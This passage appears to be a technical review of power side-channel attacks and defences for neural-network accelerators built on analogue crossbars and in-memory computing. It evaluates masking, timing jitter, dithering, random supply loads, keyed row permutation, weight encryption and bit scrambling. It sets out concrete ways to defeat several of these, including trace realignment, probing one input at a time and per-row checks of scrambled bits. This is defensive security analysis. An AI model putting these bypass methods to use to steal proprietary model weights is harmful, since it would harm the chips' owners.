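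Sapui applied masking to the in-memory XOR circuit described earlier, which combines an AES key with the cipher's substitution table. The array stores 16 versions of the table and the key, each masked with a different value m, and picks a version at random for each operation. The mask then cancels out:

(table entry ⊕ m) ⊕ (key ⊕ m) = table entry ⊕ key

The scheme needs no new circuits in the array, and the memristors can supply the random numbers. But storing 16 versions of 257 rows takes 4,112 rows, whereas Sapui's balanced design only doubles the array. In a simulation with resistive RAM, a correlation attack on the masked design failed with one million traces.

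That result is hard to explain fully, because the comparators still produce unmasked output. If their power consumption depends on that output, the mask should not hide it. The thesis also doesn't report an attack based on fluctuations instead of averages, which is the natural attack to try against masking.

### Why masks don't suit an analogue array

Sapui's masks protect a cipher that already uses XOR. A crossbar multiplies and adds, so its masks would need to work with addition. For example, each cell could store the sum of a 4-bit weight and a random number from 0 to 15, with the sum wrapping around to 0 after 15. Every stored level would then be equally likely, whatever the weight.

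But the column would add up the masked levels, so the chip would have to correct the result by subtracting the weighted sum of the masks and adding back 16 times the input for every weight that its mask had pushed past 15. It would need more arrays to calculate these corrections, and those would draw current too.

The masks would also have to change. Changing them in an analogue array means rewriting the cells, which takes energy, wears the cells out and exposes the write currents. If the masks stay the same, so does the total current for a given input, and an attacker can average it as before.

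Masking is more practical if the chip reads its weights as digital words. The chip could store several masked copies of the weights and switch between them, but with 16 copies, Siracusa's 4 MiB of MRAM would hold only 256 KiB of weights. Sixteen randomly chosen masks would also leave some signal, because they rarely have exactly eight ones and eight zeros at each bit position. The average signal would typically fall to a quarter, so an attacker would need about 16 times as many traces. A designer could avoid this leftover signal by including each mask's inverse. The multipliers would need masking too, since they leak the weights even if the memory doesn't.

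### Random timing and dithering

Correlation power analysis compares the same moment in many traces, so a chip can make the attack harder by varying the timing of its operations. In one of Sapui's designs, the delay in the comparator path changes at random between inferences.

If the delays spread an event evenly over ten positions in the trace, the signal at any one position falls to a tenth, and an attacker who looks only there needs about 100 times as many traces as without the delays. Adding the ten positions together reduces this to about ten times as many. If the attacker can recognise the event and realign the traces, most of the protection disappears. Sapui lists such alignment among the routine steps before an attack, and Casalino and colleagues cite several studies that found and removed random delays by pattern matching. The thesis gives no trace counts for the delay circuit, so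 its benefit is unknown.

Dithering adds a small random signal to the ADC's input, so the same column current doesn't always produce the same switching. In Sapui's simulations with an 8-bit converter, it raised the median number of traces from 430 to 690 and reduced the share of attacks that succeeded within 1,000 traces from 97% to 81%.

Dithering provides very little protection. At one microsecond per trace, the extra 260 traces take about a quarter of a millisecond. By the trace formula, dithering reduced the correlation by only about 21%. Making the attack 100 times longer would require added noise about ten times as strong as all the other noise combined. This noise would also enter the network's calculation unless the chip subtracted it after conversion.

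Randomness worked better in the memory that searches for the closest class vector. Sapui combined random starting voltages, staggered rows and a dithered reference. The attack that had recovered 28 of 32 bytes now recovered at most one byte, even with more than 2,000 candidates. But with 8-byte inputs, it still recovered four bytes.

### Adding a random load to the supply

*ARMOR-IMC* adds noise to the power supply instead of the calculation. It measures leakage as the standard deviation of average power across input images of handwritten digits. Moving blocks of weights away from faulty cells raised the accuracy of a badly damaged last layer from 17% to 34%, but left the leakage at about 0.059 W.

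The paper then tests two ways of using an extra load on the supply. The first gives each image the load needed to bring its total power up to a common level. This cut the leakage measure by more than 96%, but it requires knowing each image's power use in advance. According to the paper, the remaining signature is also the same on every run, so an attacker could find it by averaging.

It therefore prefers a load that varies randomly between 0.2 and 0.4 W, which increases power use by 6.5%. In one comparison with this load, total power was 4.79 to 4.97 W for digit 0 and 4.93 to 5.12 W for digit 1. The ranges overlap only between 4.93 and 4.97 W, so readings outside that overlap still distinguish the two digits.

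Averaging is a bigger problem for the random load than for the matched load. The random load has the same mean, 0.3 W, for every image, so averaging repeated measurements removes its random variation and leaves the original differences between images. Its standard deviation is about 0.058 W, roughly the same as the variation it has to hide, but averaging 100 measurements of the same image reduces this to about 0.006 W. With the matched load, less than 4% of the original variation remains however long the attacker averages. If other noise dominates the measurement, the attacker would need at least 625 times as many traces.

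The matched load would therefore be the better defence if a chip could predict its own power use well enough.

### Scrambling the connection between inputs and weights

Rahman and Burleson propose a circuit called the Keyed Permutor, which uses a secret key to decide which input drives which row of the crossbar. The owner stores the rows in the matching order, so the network still works. Someone who reads every cell of a stolen chip gets all the weights but doesn't know which input each row belongs to. A copy built without the key multiplies most pixels of an image by the weights for other pixels, so its answers are useless.

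The circuit's overhead was small in a simulated array of 256 × 128 cells in 45 nm technology. It added 5.5% to the delay, 9.8% to the power and 2.34% to the transistor count. It also lowered the column currents by 8.8%, which leaves a smaller signal for the converters. The simulation used preset weights instead of trained ones, so it doesn't show whether this affects a real network's accuracy.

Rahman and Burleson argue that the circuit is secure because it has about 2¹⁰⁹ possible keys, far too many to try. They did not test an attack. A large number of keys is necessary for security but doesn't prove much by itself. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 2⁸⁸ keys, but people solve such ciphers in newspaper puzzles.

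The permutation may be easier to break than a search through 2¹⁰⁹ possibilities. The circuit uses "triplet swaps", and 2¹⁰⁹ is very close to 6⁴², the number of ways to reorder rows within 42 separate groups of three. A 128-row array has room for exactly 42 such groups. If the circuit only reorders rows within these groups, an attacker who can test one group at a time needs at most 6 × 42 = 252 guesses.

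A power attacker may not have to guess the permutation. In the first layer, they can switch on one input and measure the resulting current. The permutor sends the voltage to the correct row, so the attacker measures that input's weights wherever they are in the array. The same method helps someone who has already read the cells and still has the working chip. They can switch on each input in turn and check which stored row matches the output, which takes 256 tests for 256 rows.

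The Keyed Permutor is therefore most useful against someone who can read the cells but can't run the chip. It could also help in deeper layers, where an attacker can't switch on one input at a time. The key has to stay secret, and changing it requires storing the rows in a new order.

The same paper adds two watermark columns with fixed patterns that the owner can check later. These could help prove who owns a copied array, but they don't make the weights harder to measure.

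### Encryption protects weights only until the chip uses them

Encryption makes the weights look random to anyone without the key, so it is a good defence against the theft of a chip that is switched off. In *WESCO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare this risk to that of discarded hard disks, from which MIT researchers recovered most of the data.

An analogue array can't calculate with encrypted weights stored as conductances, because its column sums would have no useful relation to the right answer. The chip therefore has to write the plain weights into the cells before it can run the network. The supply current then depends on the plain weights, just as it would without encryption.

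To protect the weights again at power-off, the chip has to overwrite them with the encrypted version. If an attacker cuts the power suddenly, the plain weights could stay in the cells. The rewriting also wears out the memory. A device that starts ten times a day would write each cell 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, even though its weights never change. Zhang and colleagues name this wear and the overhead of encryption and decryption as the main drawback of encrypting everything.

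Encryption is easier for a chip that reads its weights as digital words, because it can leave the encrypted weights in MRAM and decrypt each word after reading it, without writing anything back. The read current then reveals only the Hamming weight of encrypted data, which is useless without the key. However, the decryption circuit has to keep up with the memory, which in Siracusa delivers 256 bits per transfer. The circuit also becomes a target for ordinary attacks on encryption keys, and the multipliers still handle the decrypted weights.

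### Encrypting only some of the weights

To reduce the overhead, some designs encrypt only the most important weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, these designs choose the weights using the gradient or Hessian matrix, which indicate how strongly the network's error responds to each weight. Without the encrypted values, the network should make useless predictions. The cells that hold these weights still wear out faster than the rest.

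How well encrypting only some of the weights works depends on what else the attacker has. If a network has 41,000 weights and the owner encrypts 1% of them, an attacker who recovers the rest is missing only 410. They could estimate these by comparing the copy's outputs with the chip's, or by retraining the copy on a small dataset. An attacker who measures the chip while it runs can also target the encrypted weights, because the chip has decrypted them by then.

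*WESCO* scrambles the bits within each weight instead. It was designed partly to deal with faulty cells. Reordering the bits in a row of weights moves a fault from a high bit, where it does a lot of damage, to a low one. Each row needs one to three extra bits to record the order, which the chip keeps in a separate, protected memory. The area overhead is only 1.17%.

Even with two possible orders per row, an array of 128 rows has 2¹²⁸ combinations, which Zhang and colleagues conclude is too many for an attacker to search. But most trained weights are small, so their high bits follow a regular pattern. In two's complement, for instance, the high bits of a small number are all copies of its sign bit. An attacker who can read the cells could therefore check which order fits the pattern in each row separately, which would take 256 checks for 128 rows.

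The scrambling also doesn't hide a weight's Hamming weight. It moves the ones to different positions without changing how many there are, so a word-by-word read of the scrambled weight would draw essentially the same current as a read of the original.

### Weights that fade with use

*Thwarting Replication Attack against Memristor-based Neuromorphic Computing System* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a defence for stolen chips. Reading a memristor can slightly change its resistance, which alters the stored weights. The owner of a drone, for example, regularly restores its weights, but after a theft they drift and the network's answers get worse. The design targets attackers who train a copy on the chip's answers.

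Conductance drift caused by repeated reads would protect less against a power attack, because such an attack can be quick. In the team's simplified memristor model, 1,000 reads of one microsecond at 0.5 V change the conductance by about 0.01%. Half a million reads change it by about 6%, enough to affect precise analogue weights. But the drift follows a smooth curve, so an attacker could probably correct for it.

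### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence can look strong simply because nobody has adapted the attack to it. One example is MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2025 for digital networks. It protects a network's first layer by randomly skipping pixels that have little effect on the output. Skipping shifts later operations in time and hides from the attacker which weights contributed to a running total. Ding and colleagues argued that the number of traces an attacker needs would therefore grow exponentially.

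Casalino and colleagues tested this on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version. They attacked 35 weights, seven in each of five neurons, with 50,000 traces. Twenty-five of the weights belonged to important pixels, which the chip never skips.

| Test | Important weights recovered | Other weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MACPruning on, standard attack | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
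| MACPruning on, adapted attack | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

With MACPruning switched off, the standard attack recovered 34 of the 35 weights. Both it and the adapted attack missed the same important weight, so MACPruning gave practically no protection against the adapted attack.

The adapted attack exploits the defence's decisions. The program first checks whether a pixel is important and then whether to skip it, and each outcome produces a section of trace with a different length and shape. The attacker can use these differences to tell which pixels the chip processed, discard the irrelevant sections and line up the rest. The attack also recovered the other weights, because on this processor some information about a weight also leaks during the next operation.

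Casalino and colleagues made the attack easier by assuming that the attacker already knew the earlier weights in each neuron and by leaving out the first one. They made the same assumptions when they tested without the defence, so the comparison is fair.

An attacker could tell important pixels from unimportant ones even if the program were rewritten to treat them alike, because the chip skips only unimportant pixels and a skipped operation looks different from one that runs. If the chip skips each unimportant pixel half the time, the chance that it processes a given one in 20 traces in a row is about one in a million, so the attacker needs few traces. A crossbar that skipped rows at random would probably leak similar information, because an inactive row draws almost no current.
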